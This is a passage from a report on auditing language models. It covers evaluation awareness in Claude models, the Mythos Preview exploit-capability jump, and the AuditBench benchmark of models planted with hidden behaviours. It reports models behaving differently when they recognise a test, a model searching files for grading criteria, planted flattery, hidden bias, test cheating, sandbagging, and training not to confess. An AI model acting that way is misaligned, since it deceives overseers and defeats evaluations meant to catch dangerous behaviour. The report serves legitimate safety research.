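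The researchers used 100 of the scenarios to test whether this recognition affected behaviour. The unmodified model called the situation a test in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. Suppressing directions related to testing or fiction made it mention a test less often, and suppressing some of these directions made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of cases. Suppressing ten random latents with the same strength never caused misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering. In another set of scenarios, about financial crimes, suppression had no effect on misbehaviour, so awareness of being tested explains only part of the improvement over Sonnet 4.

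Anthropic also amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which made the model call scenarios tests more often and sometimes earlier. The researchers had already noticed this trend in what the model wrote during training, so the search confirmed their suspicion and added evidence about the trend's cause. In outside tests, Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising evaluations when asked to, and Anthropic concluded that the ability may have been there early on and only become more prominent. A dictionary from a single snapshot can show a concept becoming more prominent, but might miss one that formed later.

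For Claude Opus 4.5, later in 2025, Anthropic again inspected the ten latents that had risen most. On scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and crime, these included a latent for storytelling prose, possibly because the model increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction, though Anthropic calls the significance of these trends unclear. On a test of whether the model helps users deceive others, the rising latents included two for prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions. Listing the latents takes much less work than finding out what their rise means.

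Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search that started from concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. The researchers found latents that matched these concepts, and later added others they noticed while reading individual transcripts. They then sampled transcripts from reinforcement learning and flagged any in which one of these latents was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with innocent explanations, and people read the most worrying ones. In one transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched its files for the grading criteria. This method is useful for catching misbehaviour during training, but it can find only misbehaviour related to concepts the researchers had already chosen.

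Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour were modest, but a model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, which matters for every method that ends with a behavioural test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and safeguards of this kind depend on knowing which fields are dangerous.

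### How the Mythos Preview jump came to light

Claude Mythos Preview showed a large and unexpected gain in a dangerous capability. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them without help. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this and attributes the skill to general improvements, including in coding and reasoning. In April, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, who use it to secure their own software.

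The evidence came from watching the model work. In one test, Anthropic had its models attack flaws in the JavaScript engine of the browser Firefox 147. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, each model had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.6 did this once, but Anthropic's account puts Opus 4.6's best result two levels below complete control on a five-level severity scale.

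Older tests could not have shown how large the jump was. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 hacking puzzles from Cybench, and it solved them all on every attempt. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability. The Firefox test made it much easier to tell the models apart, although almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When the researchers removed these flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

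Outside tests gave similar results. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test writing attacks for known flaws, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some early comparisons had found little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and that scores on several benchmarks were almost at the maximum.

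It is less clear whether the model is also much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But these organisations also spent far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic's programme, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this area is probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious than in finding flaws.

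None of this evidence came from comparing the model's features with those of an earlier model, and the case doesn't show that such a comparison would have failed. The system card's chapter on internals covers training transcripts, reckless actions, cover-ups and awareness of tests, but has no section on a search for new skills. However, the nature of the skill suggests that it would have been hard to find in a list of exclusive latents. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most worried that the model could turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. This ability is much like that of the model in the earlier example, which only chains familiar steps more reliably.

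The case is also easier than the one an auditor fears most. Developers and governments had been testing hacking ability for years, so only the size of the jump surprised them. They had tasks that a computer can grade, since an attack either works or doesn't. An auditor looking for an unexpected gain in persuasion, for example, would have neither advantage.

### Measuring what an audit misses

Researchers can't tell what an audit of a real model missed, because nobody knows everything it should have found. They can estimate the audit's miss rate by planting capabilities in models and measuring the share that auditors fail to find when they don't know what was planted. Researchers should also include models with nothing planted, to count false alarms.

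In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. Each behaviour appears in four models: a pair that learned it from example conversations and a pair that learned it from documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess. In each pair, they used a milder method for one model and a stronger method, which also penalises confessions, for the other.

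The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
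| Many varied openings that the model's answer must continue | 51.6% |
| Reports from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Each uses a second language model to write varied inputs. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

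Part of the problem was that the agent didn't always turn evidence into the right guess. For a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, latents about government and regulation helped the agent discover a model's bias against laws on AI. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it, though several other tools did better. Success depends on the auditor as well as the tool, so a more capable agent might make better use of the same latents.

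AuditBench gives only indirect evidence about finding new capabilities. None of its tools compares the model with the original Llama, so it does not test crosscoders or activation differences. Its 14 behaviours are habits rather than skills. A study that Sheshadri and colleagues cite gives more direct evidence, because its models hid skills by deliberately doing badly on tests. Auditors who could only prompt these models could not identify them.

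Researchers could plant a skill by teaching a model to solve problems in an invented notation, after checking that the reference model cannot. They would have to mix this material into a lot of ordinary training data, because narrow training leaves traces that make an audit too easy. A method like Google DeepMind's agent could help them check that the training had few side effects. Some models should learn a skill that requires a new fact or symbol, and others should only become more reliable at steps they already know, since the two cases may require different methods. They should also vary how often the skill appears in the comparison text, from one token in a thousand to one in a hundred million.

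Such a study would need to plant many skills. If an audit found all of 20 planted skills, its true miss rate for skills of that kind could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. It would have to find all of 59 to bring this limit below 5%. The estimate would also apply to real dangerous capabilities only as far as they resemble the skills the researchers thought to plant.
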